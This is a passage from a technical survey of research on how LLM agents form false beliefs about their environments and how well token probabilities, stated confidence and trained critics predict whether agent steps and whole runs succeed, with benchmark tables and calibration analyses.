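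In 100 cases where the agent ignored an observation, the average value was close to zero before the action that produced the observation. It became clearly negative after the action but before the agent saw the result, which suggests that the agent had formed a false expectation. Seeing the result raised the value slightly, but it stayed below zero.

The researchers describe the false belief as strong, but their chart of the averages runs only from −0.4 to 0.1. A value of −0.4 reduces the odds of the true answer by about a third. That is a mild average shift for agents that treat the falsehood as settled in their next thought, although some individual false beliefs could be very strong. The researchers chose these cases because the agents had ignored the observation in their reasoning, so some disagreement with the truth was to be expected.

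To check the measurement, the researchers compared the answers with what the agent wrote in its next thought. The two matched in 96% of cases where the thought implied "no" and in 92% where it implied "yes". The researchers also cut the history to its last two turns, and 95% of the failures remained, so a long history that buried the observation was not the main cause.

The researchers then added a description of the true environment state to the history and let the agents continue. The average belief value became positive, and success rose markedly for both trained agents, although the researchers plotted the success rates without giving exact figures. This is better evidence than the counts of failed runs that the neglected information mattered, because the cases were the same with and without the description. However, the description may have included facts the agents had not yet observed.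 The researchers also didn't test the effect of adding neutral text, so the experiment can't separate a corrected belief from the effect of a fresh prompt. Training agents to write down and update their beliefs also helped, and one model's success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 70.8% to 79.1%.

### When correcting beliefs costs the task

A more accurate belief doesn't always lead to a more successful run. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, gave agents built on GPT-4o mini a list of stored beliefs about simulated environments that changed during the task. An agent could spend a step checking one belief, which replaced the stored value with the true one. The main method chose which belief to check based on its importance to the task, whether the next action depended on it, its age and the agent's stated uncertainty about it.

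In tasks where tools depended on one another, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were true at the end of a run with this method, compared with 31.3% when the agent made checks at regular intervals. When the method ignored the agent's stated uncertainty, belief accuracy rose further, to 48.8%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Checks use up steps that the agent needs for the task itself, so the most accurate set of beliefs may not be worth the steps it takes.

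Song and Cai also prove that checking only the beliefs an agent is uncertain about cannot find the false beliefs it is confident in. If an agent has ten false beliefs and is confident in six of them, such checks can find at most four.

### Removing an error from the history but not from the environment

Software that manages long runs often shortens or repairs an agent's history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when such an edit makes a past mistake look correct but leaves its effects in place. They used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills the empty slots of a plan, such as a meal or a venue for one day of the week.

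They saved 319 partly finished runs, each with a wrong value in one slot. They prepared four versions of each run's history and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continue every version from the same saved environment, for 2,552 continuations. Recovery is the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong slots that hold the right value at the end.

| Version of the history | Recovery |
|---|---|
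| Original, with the wrong action | 50.1% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a note that identifies the error and gives the right value | 65.8% |
| Wrong action rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 percentage points over the neutral note (95% interval 12.5 to 18.0). The rewritten history lowered recovery by 6.4 points relative to the original history (4.0 to 8.9), although it contained the same correct value as the truthful note. As with the failed patch, the agent saw a record of a change that was not present in the environment.

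A false belief about that one slot can't explain the whole loss. The wrong slot accounted for 2.3 of the 6.4 points, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the 4.1 points lost on the other slots. The truthful note and the rewritten action also differ in more than truth, because the note appears as a message from the user, comes at the end and leaves the error visible. Much of the note's benefit came from supplying the answer. In a separate collection, a note with only the right value raised recovery by 11.7 points, while one that pointed out the error without correcting it had no clear effect.

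About 71% of the continuations used all 24 permitted steps, so some of the differences might have changed with more steps. But the overall difference between the effects of the two edits was already present after six steps, when nearly all the agents were still working.

### The same history in two environments

The second experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues varied the environment as well as the history. They paused runs in AppWorld, the benchmark of personal apps, just after the agent wrote to a database. The runs came from 65 groups of tasks. They kept the success message or replaced it with a failure message. Separately, they restored the database to its state before or after the write. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed 1,040 continuations.

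| Message in the history | Tasks completed, write missing | Tasks completed, write present |
|---|---|---|
| Write succeeded | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Write failed | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A false message lowered success in both environments. The success message lowered success by 16.9 points when the write was missing and raised it by 10.4 when the write was present. The difference between these effects is 27.3 points (97.5% interval 14.2 to 41.5). Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the test with six more models. Of the eight models in total, six showed a positive difference with a 97.5% interval that excluded zero, and seven did with a 95% interval. GPT-4o mini did not at either level.

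False reports of failure caused a different error, duplicate rows. In the tasks where the original write had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added an exact copy in 51% of continuations when the message falsely reported that the write had failed, compared with 4% when it correctly reported success. The failure message also stated that no data had changed, while the success message was only an ordinary confirmation, so their wording may account for part of the effect.

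After a success message, agents sent the same write request again in 53% of continuations when the write was missing and in 10% when it was present. The two histories were identical at the point of restart, so this difference must have come from what the agents observed afterwards. Some agents evidently discovered the missing write, but average success was still much lower when the write was missing.

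The experiments do not show how often an agent's history disagrees with its environment in ordinary use, because the researchers created most of the disagreements. In the original AppWorld runs, all 72 writes that reported success had taken effect. A different kind of error was common in AgentCE-Bench, where the agent entered a wrong value and a tool correctly confirmed the entry. The environment held such a value in 393 of the 1,074 original runs that ended with the agent declaring the task done.

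Ordinary runs can show that false beliefs and failures occur together, but each run has only one history and one environment, so difficult tasks might cause both. Restoring the same run and changing one thing rules out that explanation. When the database stayed the same and the message changed, agents succeeded at a different rate, so the description of the environment in the history affects the outcome.

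When the success message was kept the same, the agent's success rate differed by 20.4 points depending on whether the write was in the database (95% interval 12.7 to 28.5). As with the failed patch, the history was the same in both cases, so no confidence score for the agent's first new action could have predicted this difference.

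## Token probabilities and the correctness of single actions

A confidence score is most likely to predict mistakes when the agent's history already contains everything needed to judge the action, as when a model has to click a button visible in a screenshot.

### Clicks on a visible target

In *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) gave models a screenshot and an instruction and had them write the coordinates of a click. Their main benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, has 1,581 of these tasks from 23 professional applications, such as Photoshop and AutoCAD. A click counts as correct if it falls inside a box around the target.

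The models in the main tests write each coordinate as three digits, with one token per digit. A model that hesitates between 502 and 602 may hit a neighbouring button, whereas 502 and 508 probably lie on the same one. Doubt about the hundreds digit should therefore count for more than doubt about the units digit, but an ordinary average treats them alike. Li and colleagues instead weight the entropy of each digit by its place value. For one coordinate this gives

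$$\frac{100\,H_{\text{hundreds}} + 10\,H_{\text{tens}} + H_{\text{units}}}{111}.$$

For a whole click, they pool the digits of both coordinates in the same way. They then reverse the sign, so that a higher score means more confidence, and call the result place-aware coordinate entropy.

Two clicks by the model EvoCUA-8B in Stata, a statistics program, show the difference. The entropies below use natural logarithms, so ten equally likely digits would have an entropy of 2.30. The values for the tens digits follow from the two averages.

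| Click | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Plain average | Place-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.19 | 1.75 | 2.29 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Wrong | 2.06 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.90 |

For the correct click, the model was nearly sure of the hundreds digit and almost evenly split over the units digit, where a mistake moves the click by a single pixel. For the wrong click, it was nearly sure of the units digit and almost evenly split over the hundreds digit. The plain average makes the correct click look less certain than the wrong one, while the place-weighted average makes it look more certain. Asking the model for the probability that each click was correct did not help, because it answered 0.98 for both.

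Over the whole benchmark, place weighting gave the best AUROC for each of the three main models.

| Score | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place-weighted digit entropy | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |
| Plain average of digit entropies | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| Entropy averaged over the whole response | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Mean token confidence over the whole response | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.816 |
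| Spread of ten sampled clicks | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.810 |
| Probability of "correct" when asked | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| Stated score from 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |

Restricting the entropy to the digits raised AUROC by an average of 0.034 across the three models, and weighting the digits by place added another 0.022. The stated score was worse than guessing for all three models.

Mean token confidence is a poor guide to how often a model is right. For MAI-UI-8B, it was 0.939 on ScreenSpot-Pro, where 49.4% of clicks were correct, and 0.952 on ScreenSpot-v2, a benchmark of simpler consumer screens, where 94.5% were correct. Most of the tokens in a response are formatting or reasoning, which a model can predict easily regardless of where it is about to click.

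The digit score has limits even in this favourable setting. Across eight models on ScreenSpot-v2, its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.84 and was lowest for MAI-UI-8B. In a test of five models, the most confident 5% of clicks were right 73% of the time on average, but only 46% of the time for UI-TARS-7B-SFT. The score also works only for models that write coordinates on a fixed scale with a separate token for each digit. Still, a developer could use it to hold back doubtful clicks. If EvoCUA-8B declined the 30% of ScreenSpot-Pro clicks with the lowest scores, it would avoid 56% of its wrong ones.

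In this benchmark, a click is correct if it lands inside the target's box on the screenshot, and no application has to respond. Suppose the target is a "Submit" button on a page that has frozen. The model may place the click in the middle of the button with very low digit entropy, and the click would be scored as correct even though the form would not be submitted. In the chat failure described earlier, where an agent tried to switch to another colleague and the first chat stayed open, the click may also have been well aimed. The agent's false belief begins after the click, when it assumes that the screen has changed. The digit score is computed before then, so it is the same whether or not the page responds. Li and colleagues did not test the score on multi-step tasks, where an agent would have to deal with the consequences of its clicks.

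### Tool calls that match a reference

A few tokens determine what a tool call does, as with a click. If a user asks an agent to remove a file called `slash.txt` and the agent writes `rm -rf /` instead, the command erases the whole file system. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why an agent needs to estimate whether a call is right before running it.

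The study by Subramani and colleagues is now dated, since it used Llama 3 models with 3 or 8 billion parameters. The models wrote calls to 50 tools, and a call counted as correct only if it exactly matched the one in the dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo had found those reference calls by trying out tools and reading the results. As a basic confidence score, Subramani and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each call, leaving out the formatting. The score was badly calibrated, with a smoothed expected calibration error between 0.18 and 0.31. A correction curve fitted to past calls reduced the error to 0.05 or less.

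Poor calibration is costly when mistakes are expensive. If a correct call is worth 1 and a wrong one costs $c$, running a call with probability $p$ of being right pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of 9 for a wrong call, the agent should run only calls that are at least 90% likely to be right. When Subramani and colleagues applied this threshold to the uncorrected token score, the agents lost an average of 0.32 to 1.53 per request, while an agent that ran no calls would have lost nothing.

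The paper's own method, MICE (model-internal confidence estimators), also uses the network's internal activations. It decodes each intermediate layer as if it were the last, measures how similar each resulting text is to the final call, and gives these similarities to a small classifier together with the token score. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong call, the best version gained between 0.01 and 0.02 per request, barely better than doing nothing. The token score was the most important single input to the classifiers the paper examined, so the probabilities did carry information about which calls were right, even though they were unsafe to use unadjusted.

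Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, ran a broader test with eight open-weight models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. They compared the structure of each call with a reference, so the order of the arguments did not matter. The summed log-probability of the call had an average AUROC of 0.71 to 0.81, depending on the type of task. The AUROC was highest when the function provided could not fulfil some of the requests and the model called it anyway.

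Drawing ten samples and measuring their disagreement was no better, even though it took ten times as much computation. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models' high confidence in nearly every token. The average token probability was 0.97 in function calls, compared with 0.71 in answers to general-knowledge questions. In one wrong call, Qwen2.5-7B looked up the value of a sculpture and added the argument `year=1882`, which the function does not accept. The probabilities dipped at only a few tokens, including the mistaken one, and every sample repeated the mistake. Such a dip lowers the sum of log-probabilities, but ten samples won't reveal it if the alternative is too unlikely to appear among them.

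Most of the remaining tokens are brackets, quotation marks and other required syntax. When Ye and colleagues kept only the tokens that decide which function to call and with which arguments, the calibration error of the summed score fell from 0.147 to 0.091 on the combined tasks. The ranking hardly improved, with AUROC rising from 0.76 to 0.78, and a statistical test across models showed no systematic gain.

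In both studies, the label depends on the request and the text of the call. A call to transfer $200 with the right arguments would match the reference whether the receiving account was open or closed. Ye and colleagues' tasks also ended after a single exchange, so the models never had to act on what a tool returned.

### Actions that depend on what happens next

In *Critic Experience Bank*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing the hidden environment by estimating, before an action runs, the probability that it will advance the task. They point out that a shell command can be valid and relevant but still fail because a file or permission is missing.

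They tested agents built on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Next on four benchmarks, Mind2Web (recorded web pages), Mind2Web-Live (real websites), AMEX (phone apps) and InterCode-Bash (shell tasks), and labeled the steps with fixed rules. The ranges below cover all three models, except that the perplexity range for Mind2Web-Live leaves out GPT-5.4, because the API returned no log-probabilities for 46% of its steps and the researchers filled the gaps with a neutral value.

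| Benchmark | Rule for a correct step | AUROC of perplexity | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC with past outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMEX | The tap falls inside the box that a person tapped | 0.68–0.75 | 0.66–0.76 | 0.74–0.78 |
| InterCode-Bash | The reward rises by more than 0.05, or the last step ends with a reward of at least 0.7 and no drop | 0.48–0.60 | 0.59–0.62 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mind2Web-Live | The step comes before or at the last checkpoint that the run reaches | 0.51–0.64 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.75–0.76 |
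| Mind2Web | The page element and type of action match a demonstration | 0.34–0.37 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.64–0.71 |

Perplexity distinguished right steps from wrong ones on AMEX, where the rule is almost the same as in the clicking study. It was a much weaker signal on the shell tasks and the live websites, and on Mind2Web it ranked wrong steps above right ones. If an agent built on GPT-5.4 deferred the half of its Mind2Web steps with the highest perplexity, 12.4% of the remaining steps would be correct, compared with 19.4% of all steps. A developer who chose steps for human review by perplexity would therefore catch fewer mistakes than one who chose them at random.

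Zeng and colleagues do not explain this reversal. Perplexity did equally badly (0.26 to 0.39) when GPT-5.4 relabelled the steps and accepted reasonable alternatives, so strict labels are not the only cause. One possible cause is repetition, since a model can easily predict an action that is already in its history, and repeating an action rarely advances a task.

Calibration was also poor. The researchers computed ECE using the inverse of perplexity, which equals the geometric mean of the token probabilities, as the confidence. ECE was 0.23 to 0.38 on AMEX and 0.55 to 0.81 on the other benchmarks, again leaving out the incomplete case. For stated confidence, it was 0.22 to 0.32 on AMEX and 0.34 to 0.73 elsewhere. Token probabilities are usually close to 1, but fewer than a fifth of the steps on Mind2Web were correct, so a large error was almost inevitable there. The comparison with stated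 confidence is imperfect because the models generated separate actions in that condition.

The last column of the table shows the researchers' own method, which adds evidence from earlier runs. A critic, which is the same language model with a different prompt, scores each proposed action. After each run, the model reviews the run five times and labels every step as productive or unproductive by majority vote. A bank stores each step with its label, its result, and the critic's score. Before scoring a new action, the critic receives the two most similar productive steps and the two most similar unproductive ones from the bank.

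Giving the critic similar records produced the lowest or equal lowest ECE in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, between 0.16 and 0.32. The records mainly improved calibration. For GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, they lowered ECE from 0.318 to 0.176 but raised AUROC only from 0.672 to 0.704. With random records instead, ECE still fell to 0.218. The critic may therefore benefit more from learning how often actions fail in general than from learning which kinds of action fail.

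The critic could learn from past outcomes that a certain patching tool is unreliable, which the agent's token probabilities may not reflect. But the labels come from a model that reads the transcript. If the tool prints "Done", the tests pass and nothing later contradicts them, the model will probably label the failed patch as productive. The bank would then make the critic more confident about the next patch that fails in the same way.

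### What the step labels measure

Whether a step is labelled correct often depends on choices that have little to do with the environment. Mind2Web's demonstrations record one route through each task, although there may be others. *GUI-Libra* (2026) analyses a decision with a demonstrated action, a different valid action and an invalid one. Matching against the demonstration gives both the valid alternative and the invalid action a score of zero. *OpenCUA* (2025) deals with this by having people list several acceptable actions for each step.

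Scoring actions against a single reference can also make a token score look like a better predictor of errors than it is. Suppose a page has two links to the same form, and a model gives each a probability of one half. Its action entropy is 1 bit, and it has an even chance of picking a different link from the person in the demonstration. That mismatch would count as an error, so entropy would appear to predict errors even though neither link was wrong.

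When GPT-5.4 relabelled the steps for Zeng and colleagues, it agreed with the rules on 74% to 82% of the steps in Mind2Web and AMEX. Most of the disagreements were steps that the rules had marked as wrong and the model labelled productive. In the shell tasks, a command that only lists a directory or prints a file usually earns no extra reward, so the rule also tends to count it as a mistake. After the failed patch, re-reading the file is the one step that could correct the agent's belief, but a score that matched such a rule perfectly would be low for that step.

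The rule for Mind2Web-Live has a different weakness. It labels every step up to the last checkpoint as correct and every later step as wrong, so the correct steps always come first. A score that fell with every step could therefore reach a high AUROC without any information about the actions themselves. The critic's input includes the run's history, so some of its success on this benchmark may come from detecting that the agent has stopped making progress.

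In *ExpSeek*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the mean token entropy of each response by a web-search agent built on Qwen3-8B. They labelled every step of a successful run as correct and used a second model to find the mistaken steps in failed runs by comparing them with successful ones. Entropy distinguished correct from incorrect steps with an AUROC of 0.62 for intermediate steps and 0.72 for final answers. Their explanation is that an agent exploring the web has several reasonable ways to continue, so its entropy can be high even when its step is right.

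But successful runs also contain mistakes. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. Between 4% and 14% of the steps in successful runs were incorrect, depending on the benchmark. Part of a score's AUROC against the labels in *ExpSeek* may therefore come from separating easy tasks from hard ones.

The neutral label covers exploration and failures the agent could not avoid, such as a "page not found" error from a valid address. Fan and colleagues also count every later step that depends on an error as incorrect until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. Under this rule, running the tests after the failed patch is incorrect, and so is the report that follows. One false belief can therefore lead to a long series of incorrect steps, and a score that stays high throughout will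 be wrong about all of them.

The labelling was difficult even with these rules and a training course. Two people who independently labelled the same run agreed on 89.1% of the steps ($\kappa$ = 0.77). Three language models whose labels the annotators could consult matched the final human labels on only 67% to 72% of steps, which matters for studies that rely on a model to label which steps were right.

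None of these labels records what the agent believed. An agent may wrongly think it has saved a form and still click the correct link to the next page.

### Where token probabilities are informative

Token probabilities predicted correctness best when the model could see what it needed, only a narrow range of outputs was correct, and the researchers knew which tokens determined whether the action was right. A click on a visible icon meets all of these conditions, and a function call meets them fairly well. The results of Zeng and colleagues fit this pattern. With the same models and the same formula, perplexity predicted correctness well for phone taps and poorly for shell commands. However, the benchmarks also differ in how often the agents were right, so this is not a clean test. A visible target is also not enough by itself, since Mind2Web shows the model the page it is acting on.

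A tool can also make a token score less reliable even when it works correctly and hides nothing. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, tested self-certainty, a score based on the model's whole distribution over next tokens. The score had an AUROC of 0.849 for single answers when the model answered a series of questions about a passage, but only 0.395 for single steps when it solved school mathematics problems with a calculator. The problems contained all the necessary facts, so a hidden state cannot explain the failure. Mavi and colleagues suspect that the calculator's outputs, which become part of the model's responses, distorted the probabilities. The wrong steps were detectable, since a separate model trained to recognize them reached 0.907 on the same problems.

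Lin and colleagues describe the uncertainty that comes from tools and changing environments as impossible to estimate by examining the model. The failed patch was partly different, because a stray space in the agent's own output caused the failure. The model may have given that space a low probability, and a score restricted to the right tokens might have flagged the patch before the agent sent it. That score would not have detected a tool's failure to save a correct patch.

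## Confidence during a run and the final outcome

Multiplying the confidence scores for each step to get one forecast for the whole run can fail even when every step is calibrated, as the earlier coin example from Lin and colleagues shows.

### Errors with a common cause

Multiplication ignores the correlation between steps. If two steps succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability that both succeed is

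$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In the coin example, both probabilities are ½, so this comes to $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{\rho}{4}$. The result is ½ when the steps always succeed or fail together ($\rho = 1$) and 0 when exactly one of them succeeds each time ($\rho = -1$). Multiplying the two probabilities gives ¼ in both cases.

A false belief can have the same effect as the coin. Suppose, as before, that a quarter of the edits that return "Done" have failed. The agent restarts the service, measures how it behaves with the new timeout, and writes up the result. Each step is right only if the file changed. A confidence of 0.75 in each step is then calibrated. The product of the three confidences is 0.42, but the run succeeds 75% of the time because a single fact decides all three steps. If the agent instead assumes that "Done" never follows a failure, it may give each step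 a confidence of 0.99. The product is then 0.97, which is far too high.

The product of the confidences in single answers can therefore be too high or too low. Lin and colleagues tested chains of four unrelated questions and found that overconfidence in single answers mattered much more than correlation between errors. The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the products. In the one condition where errors were detectably correlated, overconfidence accounted for a gap of 0.468, while the correlation made a difference of only 0.048.

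Errors have little chance to spread between unrelated questions, so Lin and colleagues also ran agents in ALFWorld, the simulated house described in text. Qwen3.5-9B completed 512 runs and Llama-3.1-8B completed 416, each limited to 50 steps. A planner built into the environment computed how many steps remained to the goal, and a step counted as correct if it did not increase that number. The agents played most games several times, so the researchers could separate the spread of errors from the difficulty of the game.

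If errors were independent, the accuracies of Qwen's first 20 steps would imply an error-free start in 49.0% of games, but the agent got through those steps without an error 62.2% of the time. Within a game, the correlation between getting a step right and having made no earlier error was 0.035. It rose to 0.395 under a stricter rule that required each step to make progress. For Llama, the correlations under the same two rules were 0.021, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.265. The correlation depends heavily on what counts as a correct step. Either a false belief about the house or a bad plan that the agent keeps following would produce such a correlation.

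The planner also made it possible to find each run's first error, which came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. At that step, the agents' stated confidence in the action averaged 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Recovering used up steps the agents needed for the task. A warning would have been most useful at the first error, when their confidence was still high.

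### Overconfidence late in a run

At every step, Lin and colleagues also asked the agents for the probability that the whole run would succeed. The table shows this forecast minus the actual success rate among runs that reached the same point, so a positive number means overconfidence. Runs on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, lasted only about three steps.

| Agent and task | Runs that succeeded | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
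|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 forecasts. An agent can become overconfident without becoming surer if it does not lower its forecast as the run continues. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs succeed, 55 of them within 40 steps, and that all 40 failures continue to the step limit. At step 41, 45 runs remain and only five of them will succeed. An agent that forecasts 0.6 at every step is calibrated at the start but overconfident by 0.49 at step 41.

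An average over all steps can hide this change. Qwen2.5-32B's overall calibration error of 0.125 combined underconfidence at the start with overconfidence at the end. A single correction curve for all steps reduced the overall error to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged.

In ALFWorld, the agents' confidence in their individual steps was too low, while their confidence in the run as a whole was too high. Late in the run, Qwen's confidence in its next step was 0.31 too low and its forecast for the run was 0.42 too high. A developer would therefore have to work out the correction for each score separately.

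### How a step counter can predict failure

In ALFWorld, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the agent's forecast did. A model that used only the step number had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for the stated forecasts. Llama tended to be more confident in the runs that failed.

The step number predicts the outcome well because successful runs end early. For example, a successful run of 5 steps and a failed run of 30 make 150 pairs with one step from each run. A score that falls by one at each step ranks the successful run's step higher in 135 of these pairs and ties in 5. Its AUROC is 0.92, although it contains no information about what the agent did. This effect, which researchers call a depth confound, raises the AUROC of any score that falls over time. One such score is the running product of step confidences, which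 can only stay the same or fall. In ALFWorld it had an AUROC of 0.732 for Qwen, no better than the step number.

The total length of a run is even more informative, but it is unknown until the run ends. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of its three-step runs and 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. Adding the total length to the step number raised AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645. A study that tests a live warning system on finished runs can therefore overstate how well the system would work in use.

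The step number does not always predict the outcome well. For Gemini on HotpotQA, where most runs had similar lengths, the step number's AUROC was 0.495, and both the stated forecast and the product of step confidences ranked runs significantly better.

### Token scores averaged over a run

Few studies compare token probabilities with the outcomes of runs that change a database. Oh and colleagues did so on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. They averaged each score over the whole run and tested how well it separated successes from failures.

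| Agent and domain | Runs that succeeded | Negative log-likelihood | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The AUROCs range from 0.47 to 0.69, and only GPT-4.1's scores in telecom had a statistically significant correlation with success. Kimi-K2.5 failed so rarely in telecom that its AUROCs there are imprecise. In retail, where it failed more than half the time, its token scores predicted the outcome slightly worse than guessing would.

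Oh and colleagues also plotted uncertainty during the runs. In telecom, it fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than successful ones. An agent could produce this pattern if it wrongly believes it has finished, or if it has given up and is writing a routine goodbye.

A run on this benchmark can fail because the agent is wrong about the database or because it misunderstands what the customer wants. These AUROCs therefore measure how well confidence predicts failure from any cause, and there is no separate figure for runs where the agent was wrong about the database.

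Question-answering agents gave similar results. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) tested agents that write Python code to call tools, and compared their stated confidence with token confidence from either the last step or the whole run. The table gives the AUROCs on SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (difficult science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions).

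| Score | SimpleQA | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| Token confidence, last step | 0.699 | 0.614 | 0.604 |
| Token confidence, whole run | 0.692 | 0.649 | 0.551 |
| Trained calibrator | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

Token confidence was slightly better than stated confidence on the two easier benchmarks. The calibrator performed best. It is a logistic regression that selects from 48 features of the run's token probabilities, such as how they change from step to step and how much they vary within a step. The features also include the number of steps and the lengths of the outputs, so some of the improvement may come from length alone.

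The calibrator's largest gain was in calibration. On Humanity's Last Exam, it had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.686 for the last step's token confidence. Its AUROC there was only 0.644, so it estimated how often the agent fails much better than it distinguished failed runs from successful ones.

### Confidence halfway through a search

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined when confidence becomes informative. They tested five open-weight models, ranging from 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, as agents with a search engine and a tool for reading web pages. The agents answered 200 questions from BrowseComp (which require long searches for obscure facts), 289 from its Chinese counterpart, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per run, for a total of almost 26,000 runs.

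The researchers recorded stated confidence and four token scores at every step: perplexity, entropy, the highest entropy of any token, and the log-loss of the least likely token. They divided each run of at least 11 steps into tenths and calculated AUROC at each point for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, no score had an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% every average was still below 0.70. At the end, the AUROC for stated confidence jumped to 0.85.

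Token scores were much less reliable at the end of a run. The AUROC of the last step's perplexity averages 0.67 over the 15 combinations and ranges from 0.48 to 0.85. Averaging perplexity over the whole run gave even worse results for DeepSeek-V3.2, with AUROCs of 0.27 to 0.39. Its failed runs had lower perplexity than its successful ones, so selecting the most confident runs would have favored failures. Li and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Repeated searches may contribute, just as repeated actions may on Mind2Web.

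More elaborate uses of the same scores helped little, if at all. Taking the lowest stated confidence so far raised the average halfway through a run from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers that combined all five scores did no better than stated confidence alone at any point.

### Changes of direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, and stated its confidence as 70%, then 65%. It then dropped that approach, so those ratings no longer applied to its current search. After it added the Nobel Prize to its searches, its confidence fell to 55%. The next step led to the right person, and by the end its confidence was 95%.

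To count these changes, the researchers looked for 24 kinds of phrase, such as "let me try a different approach". At least one appeared in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Checked against human labels, this method produced almost no false alarms but missed about a quarter of the changes.

Confidence correlated only weakly with success in the five steps before the last switch (below 0.15), but the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. Difficult questions might both cause more switching and make confidence a poorer predictor of success, so the researchers grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how often it answered them correctly. AUROC rose in every group between the point just before the last switch and five steps after it, from 0.490 to 0.742 on hard questions, from 0.539 to 0.821 on medium ones, and from 0.567 to 0.766 on easy ones.

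Difficulty therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, but time might explain part of it. The steps after the last switch are closer to the end of the run, when the agent has read more pages and may already have found an answer. Comparing these steps with steps from runs that had the same number of steps left but no recent switch would help separate the effect of the switch from the effect of time.

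The wording of the question also matters. During the run, the main prompt asked how likely the next step was to bring relevant information, not how likely the agent was to succeed. Li and colleagues tried two other prompts with one model and found the same late rise, but both asked whether continuing along the *current* path would lead to the right answer. An agent that expects to change direction can reasonably give a low number and still expect to succeed.

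### Searches and commands

Searching the web barely changes it, so after a bad search an agent can start again and lose only time. Most failures come from not finding or not recognizing the answer. But a terminal command may delete a file or alter a program, and the agent has to deal with the result in later steps. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test on TerminalBench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence, averaged over the three benchmarks for the search tasks.

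| Model | Search, halfway | Search, end | Command line, halfway | Command line, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.583 | 0.855 | 0.655 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.585 | 0.851 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.594 | 0.852 | 0.717 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.561 | 0.876 | not tested | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.671 | 0.820 | not tested | not tested |

Confidence halfway through a run was more informative on the command line for all three models tested there. The agents also changed direction less often, about twice per run. This fits the idea that lasting changes tie the outcome to earlier steps. However, terminals also print error messages, and some tasks may be easy to recognize as too hard. Li and colleagues give no token scores for these tasks, so the finding applies only to stated confidence.

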